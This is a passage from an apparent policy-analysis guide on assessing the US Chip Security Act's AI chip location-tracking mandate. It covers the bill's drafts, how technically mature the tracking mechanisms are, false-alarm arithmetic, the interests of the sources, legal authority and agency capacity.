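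The new test of diversion is easier to pass than the old test of location. If a company moves a chip from Singapore to Malaysia without permission, the chip fails the old test, but it fails the new one only if Commerce has listed Malaysia as a destination of concern. CSIS names Malaysia as a key diversion hub, so an assessor would want to know whether the looser test misses an early warning of diversion.

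The change to the reporting trigger may be the most important. Under the May text, a company that never looked for missing chips would seldom have had anything to report. Under the committee version, a company has to report if its mechanism still cannot confirm that nothing is wrong after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. If Commerce chose the signal method, a chip that its owner had switched off could lead to a report. The main worry therefore shifts from too few reports to too many, and the assessment depends heavily on how many BIS staff are assumed to be available to read them.

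The wider choice of mechanisms means that each one has to be assessed separately. Newsroom America describes the signal method as the toughest option. Audits need inspectors and the cooperation of foreign data centres, and attestations need companies to tell the truth. Rehman objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. How well the law works would depend heavily on which method Commerce picked, and the committee text left that decision for later.

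Later deadlines make the law easier to carry out but delay any benefit. CSIS criticised the original six-month deadline, arguing that major chip design changes take two to three years. That objection is now much weaker, because the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 text both state that nothing in the law directs Commerce to mandate hardware-based location verification or, in the later wording, physical changes to hardware. But stronger mechanisms could now arrive four years after enactment instead of three, or not at all.

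The June 2026 text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill, would have Commerce study the available mechanisms first and report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 days and finish it within a year. The duty on chips would apply only as far as it was consistent with the study's recommendations. The final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, where the committee text had said that it "includes" one. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The amendment fills one gap in the original by treating violations as violations of the 2018 export control act, but it still provides no money. Anyone assessing the amendment would have to predict the result of a study that Commerce had not begun.

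In July 2026 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and Faisal says his was the last approval needed. The negotiated bill, released on 8 December, included all three acts. It was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that relays reports from the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg.

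As of 9 December, the Chip Security Act was not law. The Techkoll article does not give the deadlines, mechanisms or reporting trigger that the negotiators had settled on. An assessor would need to take those from the bill, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), not from the earlier drafts.

### When a specification is too narrow

These revisions create the opposite danger, that an assessment fits one draft too closely to be useful for the next. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* responds to the original bill, which required exporters to equip chips with location-tracking mechanisms. Its concern about new vulnerabilities still applies to the signal method, but much less to a company that complies by letting inspectors count its servers.

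Mixing drafts of a bill is just as bad. CSIS describes a bill with a 180-day deadline and an explicit exclusion for consumer hardware. The May 2025 text had that deadline but no exclusion, while the July draft had such an exclusion but a one-year deadline. CSIS seems to have combined the two, which makes the bill look more rushed than the July draft and narrower than the May text.

Supporters can misread the text too. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The clause it quotes says only that the act must not be read as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban. The June 2026 text has a similar clause and leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

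A precise number can also give the false impression that somebody has worked it out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested banning lethal autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small drones that kill people. Green-Lowe suspected that the figure came from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which dealt with exploding musket balls, and he wanted researchers to replace it with a limit with a firmer technical basis.

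Assessors can deal with changing drafts by recording which version they assessed and keeping the details that may change separate from the rest. For chip tracking, every draft raises the questions of whether BIS can act on a report and whether developers can rent computing power abroad. The engineering schedule, the cybersecurity risk and the number of false alarms depend on the mechanism, the deadline and the reporting trigger, so an assessor can estimate them under two or three plausible options for each of those details. When "includes" became "may include" in June 2026, an assessor who had done this would have had to revise the estimate of reports reaching BIS and the links that depend on it, but could have kept most of the other work.

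## Testing whether the technology can do what the proposal needs

The May 2025 text of the Chip Security Act assumed that at least one technique for locating chips would be ready on the day the bill became law. To check an assumption like this, an assessor can list the technical functions the proposal depends on, rate how mature each one is, name the adversary it must withstand, look for a prototype, and say what test result would change the rating.

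The list comes first because a single immature function can hold back all the others. To check a chip's location by exchanging signals with it, which is the most demanding of the bill's mechanisms, someone has to supply at least five things:

- a chip that can prove its identity
- software on the chip that answers a signal
- trusted servers near enough to time the answer usefully
- a network connection between the chip and a server
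- a rule for deciding when a late or missing answer is suspicious

These are at very different stages. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already contains secure hardware that could do the first job. The last item isn't hardware, and there seems to be hardly any public evidence on how well it would work.

### Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms

In April 2026 Ansari rated the maturity of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify what chip owners say about their chips, and seven enforce rules. He collected them from proposals published since 2022 and merged those that overlapped. He rated them on a four-level scale that corresponds to technology readiness levels, an engineering scale that runs from 1 (an idea) to 9 (proven in use).

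| Rating | Readiness levels | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud companies' billing records, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Locating chips by signal delay, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | Meters on the chip that count computations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in hardware |
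| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

Ansari gives several mechanisms two ratings, one for an easy version and one for a hard version. Software can tell AI training from other computing by signs such as power draw and network traffic, and in one line of research it did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. He rates this as deployable where cloud customers cooperate, but as near-term where they disguise their work, because nobody had systematically tested that case. Locating chips by signal delay is near-term if software does it, but requires R&D if the chip needs built-in hardware that strongly resists tampering.

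The on-chip meter shows how far a detailed design can be from a product. One published design spreads small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, but Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attack. He also cites an assessment that found no functional prototype of any on-chip mechanism.

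Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would suit four settings: domestic regulation, a deal between two countries, a treaty with its own inspectors, and voluntary action by industry. Domestic regulators can do a lot with existing tools, such as cloud companies' records and ability to cut off customers. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that doesn't depend on trust. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

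His own lists soften that finding a little. He names six mechanisms as the core of a treaty system. Four require R&D: on-chip meters, proof of training, a tamper-proof processor that records what a chip does, and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which he rates as deployable, and controls on the chip supply chain, which are already partly in force. Negotiators could start with those two and accept weaker assurance until the rest were ready.

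The wait matters because governments can demand new hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this leverage will erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and about 2036 in an optimistic one. If work had begun in mid-2026, on-chip metering would be widely deployed between the end of 2031 and mid-2034, based on estimates by Aarne and co-authors, so only the fastest schedules would meet the 2032 date. Ansari advises governments to fund the research now and not to pass laws that treat these mechanisms as if they existed.

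Ansari's ratings have several limits. He based them on his own reading of the literature, without a panel of experts or an independent review. He rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. But chip companies and intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret, and he did not verify the engineering figures he quotes. The literature on some mechanisms is also thin. For example, his entry on locating chips relies heavily on a single analysis, by Brass and Aarne.

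In one place he mixes technical and political feasibility. He rates remote disablement of chips as "requires R&D" technically but "speculative" politically, because importing countries would object to a foreign off-switch. The objection is reasonable, but readiness levels don't measure political acceptability, which an election can change in a day without any progress on the chip itself.

### Choosing the adversary

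A mechanism that works with honest customers may fail against a determined opponent, so a rating is of little use unless the assessor specifies the opponent. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of opponent.

- Commercial actors want to avoid fees or reporting. They would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and Ansari thinks current security techniques can in principle deal with them.
- Well-resourced groups outside government, working from countries with lax enforcement, could also attack the hardware itself, though only selectively.
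- States have specialist laboratories that could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip. Doing that to thousands of chips would cost too much, so Ansari worries more about a state that interferes with chips during design or manufacture.

How secure he needs the hardware to be depends on the adversary, but it never has to be impossible to defeat. For the first two kinds of adversary, cheating only has to cost more than complying. If the adversary is a state, an attack has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for with nuclear material.

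Most chip smugglers seem to fall into the first two groups. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how smuggling usually works. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company vanishes. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

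These are traders rather than laboratories, but they have a lot of money at stake. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. At that scale, a smuggling network could afford to spend millions of dollars on a way around the check if it worked on every chip. A check that smugglers could defeat only by opening up each chip would be much more secure than one with a single flaw in its software. If Chinese state agencies helped the buyers, the assessor would also have to plan for the third kind of adversary.

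### Locating a chip by signal delay

The method starts with a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Because the signal travels out and back, a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150*t* km away.

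Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so for ordinary internet traffic the realistic limit is about 100*t* km, where *t* is the reply time in milliseconds. If a reply takes 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum, and probably within 1,000 km. An assessor should use the larger figure to rule a place out, because some links are faster than fibre.

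Suppose that a licence allows a chip to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets the chip's reply after 10 ms. That is too soon for the chip to be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Shenzhen, where traders have openly sold smuggled chips, would be about 2,600 km away and would need at least 2,600 km ÷ 150 km/ms ≈ 17 ms to reply, whatever its owner did to the network.

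If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen and Shanghai. It could also be in Johor behind a slow connection. Congestion, indirect routes and a dishonest owner can all add delay, which can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that a chip is far away, though a fast one does prove that it is nearby. The server should send many signals and use the fastest reply, since that one has the least added delay.

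The time a chip takes to prepare its reply also adds to the measured round trip. If it needs 2 ms, a chip in the room next to the server looks as if it could be 300 km away. That would hardly matter for a server in Singapore, which is far from China. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the whole round trip, including the preparation time, took less than a millisecond. The same technology could therefore work well for chips in Malaysia but be almost useless for chips in northern Vietnam.

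Estimates of how many servers the method needs differ widely. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari relies on, expected "several dozen" to be enough. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers, placed near the world's large data centres. The higher figure may simply reflect a wish for tighter limits, because a nearer server gives a smaller circle. Before using either number, an assessor needs to know what distance that many servers would let a government rule out.

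These calculations depend on the reply coming from the right chip. If someone copied the secret key or gained control of a server, the timing would prove nothing. Ansari thinks the method is harder to fool than GPS, and regards large-scale, purpose-built spoofing as a theoretical concern for now. A more basic problem with GPS is that its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

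### Prototypes and Fleet Intelligence

According to Transformer, a demonstration on H100 chips succeeded using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, also mentions demonstrations on H100s, as does the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. These may all be the same demonstration. Public accounts seem to lack the numbers an assessor would want most: how tight the distance limits were, how many chips took part and how often a chip in the right place failed the check.

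Without those numbers, the demonstration fits Ansari's near-term rating. His table puts "functional prototypes" in the top category, which could suggest a higher rating. But on the usual readiness scale, a technique that works in a laboratory is at level 4, and only a prototype that works in its real operating environment reaches level 7.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. At the time, the company would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool against smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The system covers more than 100,000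 data-centre chips and estimates location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Ansari's April rating is probably already out of date for data centres that cooperate, because a production system exists. It is still unclear whether the technology works against smugglers. The companies that have to install the software deal openly with Nvidia, and 100,000 chips is less than a quarter of the 450,000 that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. An assessor could reasonably rate software-based location checks as deployable when the owner is willing and near-term when the owner is hostile.

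It is also uncertain how quickly the industry could extend such checks to all exported chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already built into its processors. If so, companies could avoid redesigning the chip, and IAPS estimates the work could take as little as six months. That would have used up the 180 days in the original bill, leaving no time to fix problems, but would leave some time to spare under the one-year deadline in later drafts.

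### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if few chips have been diverted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million chips are subject to the check and smugglers have diverted 1% of them, or 10,000. If the check catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 9,500 diverted chips and 9,900 others, so just over half of its alarms will be false.

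- Real alarms: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- False alarms: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900
- Share of alarms that are real: 9,500 ÷ 19,400 ≈ 49%

So about half the alarms from a check that is right about 99% of the time would be false. Catching 99% of diverted chips would raise the share of real alarms to only 50%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 91%. If smugglers had diverted only 0.1% of the chips, fewer than one in eleven of the original check's alarms would be real.

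Repeated checks make this worse. If each honest chip had an independent 1% chance of failing each weekly check, about 41% of honest chips would fail at least once in a year (1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41). If failures were independent, raising an alarm only after two in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 1% per week to 0.01% per pair of weeks, but it would catch about 90% of diverted chips instead of 95%.

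In practice the failures would often not be independent. A firewall that blocks the signal this week will block it next week, for every chip in the building, so the second check adds nothing. But clustered false alarms can be easier to resolve, since 9,900 of them might come from ten large data centres and be cleared up with one phone call to each. Diverted chips can also arrive in shipments of thousands. An assessor should therefore estimate how many sites would raise an alarm, as well as how many chips.

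Nobody can do this properly without a measured false-alarm rate, and location checks are not the only method that lacks one. Ansari found no published rate for detecting AI training from a data centre's power use, another method on his list, although he rates it as deployable for coarse detection.

A modest trial could supply one. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If 300 honest chips all pass, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000 passes, the limit drops to 0.1%. Because chips in one building share a connection, the testers would need to spread them over many sites and networks, including firewalled ones. They would also have to move some chips in secret and pay a skilled team to try to get a distant chip cleared.

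The assessor can say in advance how the results would change the rating. If fewer than 0.1% of the honest chips fail and the team cannot get a distant chip cleared, the method is deployable against commercial smugglers. If the team succeeds with an attack that would work on every chip, the method needs further development. If honest chips fail at 5% of sites for ordinary network reasons, the physics is sound but the alarm rule needs revision. The CAIS Action Fund reports that trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the bill takes effect. It calls this a catch-22 because the same associations oppose deployment. A trial with a few thousand widely spread chips would answer much of the associations' concern and would not need a mandate first.

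### Weighing what interested parties say

Until somebody publishes such a trial, the argument about feasibility relies heavily on statements from people with something to gain. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which questioned the feasibility of the mandates in March 2026, represents companies that would have to carry them out. Representative Bill Foster, who reports that Nvidia gave private assurance that the mandates are feasible, is a cosponsor of the bill.

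Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster made his claim to MIT Technology Review, which published it on 12 November 2026. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's people responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." Several outlets have repeated the story, but they all draw on that one interview, so they count as one source.

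If Nvidia's staff did say this, it deserves weight, because it undercut their own trade group's position and people seldom volunteer facts that hurt their case. But only Foster reports the remark, and it helps his bill. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and when he told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available, independent technical experts interviewed by the agency agreed. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". A campaign group selected that quotation, but it is public and Nvidia could dispute it, so it is better evidence than a private conversation.

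The statements may not conflict. A method can be feasible to develop and still be untested, and "this" in Foster's anecdote could mean anything from a software update for willing customers to a system that withstands smugglers. The association's "potentially infeasible" is also vague, because it could refer to the physics, the deadline or the number of chips. For each claim, an assessor should ask which function on the list the speaker meant, by what date it would have to work and against which adversary.

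It also helps to check whether a source's statements change with its interests. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although, as Transformer pointed out, the evidence available at the time suggested otherwise. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The earlier denial is a reason to discount what Nvidia says about smuggling when the truth would be inconvenient for the company.

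By then Nvidia's incentives had changed. Congress was about to decide on a mandate, so the company had reason to make its voluntary tool, Fleet Intelligence, look effective. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony for the same hearing, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is more believable, partly because it limits what he was claiming for the tool.

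Nvidia's actions are stronger evidence than anything it said. It runs location software on more than 100,000 chips and makes some of its customers install it, so it can't easily argue that tracking is infeasible in general. It can still argue that nobody has shown the software works against people who want to defeat it.

Supporters of the bill have interests too, and an assessor should discount their claims in the same way. Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology back the bill, and a mandate might well bring them business. *Transformer* discloses that the Future of Life Institute, where Petrie works, funds its publisher. Petrie also designed the security blocks in Ansari's discussion of on-chip meters, so Ansari's paper and the *Transformer* article are not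 fully independent of each other on what chips can do.

Data is the most useful thing to ask any of these parties for. Nvidia could report what share of the chips in Fleet Intelligence fail to show a plausible location in an ordinary week, and whether the software has ever detected a chip that was moved without permission. The association could say which of the five functions it thinks its members cannot supply.

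## Testing legal authority, administrative capacity and political support

Even a chip-tracking method that worked perfectly would need someone with the legal power to require it, an agency to run it, and support from enough politicians. Each of these needs its own test, because a court can block a rule even if it is popular, and an agency can fail to carry out a rule even if it is lawful.

### Who has the power to act

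In the United States, a federal agency can make binding rules only where Congress has given it the authority. The first step in a legal assessment is therefore to check whether an existing statute covers the proposal. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against deceptive advertising that uses AI because its statute covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If no statute fits, Congress has to pass a new one. The president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but can't give them new powers, and the next president can revoke those instructions.

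Rules on the government's own use of AI show why the legal basis matters. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) point out in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* that an executive order of December 2020 told agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, and that Congress later wrote this duty into law. In 2024 a White House memorandum added duties to notify people about the use of AI and to let them opt out. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya*, the memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 dropped both duties and kept the inventories. The new administration could not have abolished the inventories by memorandum alone, because Congress had required them, though it may have wanted to keep them anyway.

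States can act too. The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, and Congress had not overridden them when *Between Niti and Nyaya* appeared in November 2026. A state can require AI companies to report incidents, as California does, but only the federal government runs export controls, so chip tracking depends on Congress and the Commerce Department. A federal bill like the one Anthropic circulated could also override some state laws.

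### What the end of Chevron deference changed

Courts can strike down a federal rule if it violates the Constitution, if the agency skipped a required procedure, or if the agency had no authority to make it. Challenges to an agency's authority became easier to win in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the doctrine of Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

Under Chevron deference, named after a 1984 case, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), a post from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor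 of more than 1 horsepower isn't small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. A court today would decide for itself which reading was best, giving weight to the department's view only as far as it found the reasoning persuasive.

Before the ruling, LawAI predicted that ending the doctrine would lead to fewer and less aggressive regulations. It expected AI policy to suffer more than most because courts had deferred most readily on technical and fast-changing subjects. Agencies also often have to apply old statutes to AI. The FTC's statutory wording on unfair and deceptive practices dates from 1938, so a company can easily argue that Congress never meant it to cover a new use of AI. LawAI's forecast was based on legal reasoning, so an assessor should check it against how courts have treated comparable rules since 2024.

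Congress can protect a new law by giving the agency explicit discretion. In LawAI's example, a law authorises the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" as it sees fit. A court would then ask whether the definition fell within the department's discretion, even if the judges would have chosen another.

Some drafts of the Chip Security Act would probably survive a lawsuit better than others. Under the May 2025 text, a company could have argued in court about which location techniques were "feasible and appropriate". The committee version of March 2026 gave Commerce more discretion by letting it accept methods that the text didn't list. But companies might never get the chance to sue. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agencies, and a tracking rule might share that exemption if Congress ties it closely enough to that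 act.

An assessor without legal training can do a useful first check by marking the terms on which the proposal depends and asking who gets to decide what each one means. Any further legal analysis needs a lawyer.

### Whether agencies could run four common proposals

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine four of the most common proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each proposal, they ask whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether the executive branch could run the scheme. They deliberately leave out whether Congress would pass it.

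Disclosure means that developers or users of AI publish information about their systems. It seems to demand little of the regulator, because companies do most of the work and it takes little expertise to demand everything "relevant". It also needs less political agreement than a ban. Lawmakers who disagree about whether the police should use facial recognition may still agree that the police should reveal when they use it.

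Some of the information may be impossible to produce, though. Federal guidelines tell developers to outline a project's potential impacts, but developers may be unable to predict them. Researchers also don't agree on how to explain why a large model gave a particular answer. Somebody also has to check what companies publish. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of nutrition information on about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

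The US government has struggled even to disclose its own use of AI. About thirty Stanford students needed more than a year to compile a list of federal uses, partly because officials defined AI so differently. US Customs and Border Protection added its facial scanning system to the official inventory only after academics pointed out that it was missing.

Under registration, developers give the government information about certain models, usually before releasing them. Deciding which models to cover is technically difficult. Researchers have no agreed measure of whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and a model that falls below a threshold on release may cross it once someone connects it to new software tools. The amount of compute used in training is easier to measure, but better algorithms can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. A regulator that kept lowering the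 threshold in response could be overwhelmed. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote, so registering even a small fraction of them would create a lot of paperwork.

Companies may also avoid the duty to register, or ignore it. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. Researchers found that almost 55% of the clinical trials they sampled had broken federal rules on reporting results. Officials could impose penalties of thousands of dollars a day for late reporting, but had been reluctant to do so.

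Chip registration avoids the worst of the technical problems because chips are countable physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Evasion and weak enforcement are still problems.

Licensing goes further, because nobody may develop or release a covered model until the government approves it. The regulator therefore needs a standard for judging models. This is hard to set because a general-purpose model has no typical use for a test to imitate, whereas car safety tests can imitate common accidents. Developers also update their models often, so the regulator has to decide which updates need a new licence. Licensing would be hard to enforce against developers abroad, and heavy requirements could shut out smaller companies.

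However, the United States already licenses some AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024. It has begun to approve certain future updates in advance, though not updates that extend a device to a different group of patients. So licensing is possible for narrow products with a known use. The doubts Guha and colleagues raise apply mainly to general-purpose models, which are the subject of most licensing proposals.

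Auditors check whether a system meets a standard, so a standard has to exist first. New York City required bias audits of hiring software and then twice postponed enforcement because so many people asked what the audits had to contain. Standards can take decades to develop and put into use. US government scientists and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard followed in 1986. The government didn't take ten fingerprints at all its visa offices and airports until 2008.

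Auditors also need to be independent and consistent. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have tightly limited what the auditor examined. People also had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. In an experiment in India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when someone other than the company they inspected paid them. Honest inspectors can also disagree. Health inspectors who saw identical conditions differed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation, but a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent.

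One remedy is to inspect the auditors' work. Congress set up a board to do this for company audits after the Enron scandal, and Guha and colleagues suggest a similar body for AI. Several studies have found that the accounting board improved the quality of audits, yet about 40% of those it inspected in 2022 were still deficient. AI auditing is also new, whereas accounting had been a profession for generations by then.

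All four proposals depend on technical staff that the government lacks. Fewer than 1% of people who completed an AI PhD in 2022 went into public service. Some reformers want to concentrate the available talent in one new AI agency, but at least eight agencies already regulate AI in their own fields, such as medical devices, housing and self-driving cars. The new agency would have to take over their powers or coordinate with all of them. Guha and colleagues advise against creating a new agency.

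### Rules that miss their harm and goals that conflict

A scheme that an agency could run may still be the wrong one. Guha and colleagues describe two ways this happens. They call the problem "misalignment", a word borrowed from the debate about whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Vertical misalignment means that a rule doesn't fit the harm it is meant to reduce. Guha and colleagues' main example is a 2023 exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training used chatbots to look for information relevant to starting a pandemic. Reports of the exercise encouraged calls to license or restrict AI models. Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia and found similar pointers there. They argued that closer checks on the laboratories that make genetic material might do more good than rules for chatbots.

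The comparison covers only chatbots from 2023, and models have become far more capable since then, so it is weak evidence against restricting AI now. An assessor can still usefully ask whether the same people could cause the same harm without the thing the rule controls. For chip tracking, the assessor would ask this about Chinese developers who can rent computing power abroad.

Horizontal misalignment means that a proposal's goals conflict with each other. To check whether a system discriminates by race, an auditor needs data on people's race, but privacy law requires agencies to collect as little personal data as they can. When a presidential order required agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 agencies reported that data problems got in the way. Guha and colleagues think such conflicts become visible only once a proposal is specific, which is another reason to write out the details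 first. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act has such a conflict, between stopping diversion and protecting American companies. Its drafters left Commerce to settle it through its power to waive the requirements.

The names of the four proposals can also mislead. A disclosure rule that costs millions of dollars to comply with works much like a licence, because only rich companies can stay in the market. An assessor should look at what a rule makes people do rather than at its name.

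Besides independent audits, Guha and colleagues recommend a system for reporting AI incidents, similar to the one for side effects of medicines. They think it needs little technical or institutional capacity, but they test this idea less thoroughly than the other four, and some of their own evidence counts against it. Most sponsors in a sample of clinical trials failed to report results on time, and AI companies might also fail to report their accidents. Defining a reportable incident is another problem, since California decided that the hack of Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold. Incident reporting may still be the easiest place to start, but it would need the same checking as any other disclosure rule.

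### How much of its AI policy the US government carries out

Much of that analysis relies on comparisons with food, medicine and accounting. More direct evidence comes from checking whether US agencies have done what AI policy already requires.

In October and November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues searched public records for evidence that the government had carried out two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The three texts contained 45 requirements, of which the researchers could verify fewer than 40%. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Roughly half or more had published no inventory of their AI systems, including some agencies that clearly used machine learning.

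The researchers used only public documents, so they may have missed work that agencies did but didn't disclose. But where agencies had a duty to publish a document, its absence means they didn't comply. In a related white paper, Lawrence, Cui and Ho wrote that the results suggested "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap". The instructions were also unclear about which agencies had to comply and what counted as AI, so the people who drafted them share the blame. Staffing also matters outside AI. Lawrence and colleagues cite a study of 22,000 regulations which found that vacant posts, too few staff and heavy workloads in the White House office that reviews regulations had held back rules the president wanted.

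Compliance was much better two years later. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined what agencies had done by October 2024 under a newer executive order. Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they didn't use AI. By comparison, 5 of 40 agencies (12%) had published the plans required under the 2019 order. The GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the other requirements it reviewed, which were due in March 2024. Wang and colleagues note that the White House had paid far more attention to implementation this time.

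The two percentages exaggerate the improvement, because the later one covers only large agencies. Of all 266 agencies that Wang and colleagues examined, 55 (about 21%) had published a plan or statement. Publishing a plan is also one of the easier things a government can ask of an agency. Of the 42 agencies with actual plans, 25 reported that they were developing guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards, and 9 explained how the safeguards worked. Of the chief AI officers appointed, 89% already had another senior job.

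Agencies owed these duties to their own government. Supervising companies that might resist or lie is probably harder, so an assessor should expect a new regulatory scheme to do worse than these figures. The June 2026 amendment on chip tracking would give Commerce a year to finish its rule. When 24 of the largest agencies had 180 days just to publish a compliance plan, 5 missed the deadline, though they caught up within weeks. An assessor could sensibly treat one year as the best case for chip tracking and estimate how much of the benefit would remain if the rule took two.

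### The arithmetic of approvals

A programme can also fail because too many people have to agree to it. In their 1973 book *Implementation*, the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, which had money and political goodwill but created few jobs. They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each agreement is independent of the others, the chance of getting all 70 is:

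- with a 99% chance at each: 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 49%
- with a 95% chance at each: 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 3%

At 95% each, the odds are already below even after 14 approvals.

Real programmes succeed more often than this, for two reasons. First, approvals are not independent. Officials in one department tend to agree with each other, and a minister's support can settle a dozen questions at once. If the 70 approvals fall into seven groups of ten, and each group is approved or refused as a whole with a 95% chance of approval, the chance of success is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Second, a refusal is rarely final. If sponsors can reapply once after each refusal, again with a 95% chance, the chance of getting each approval rises to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and the chance of getting all 70 rises to about 84%, even if the approvals are independent.

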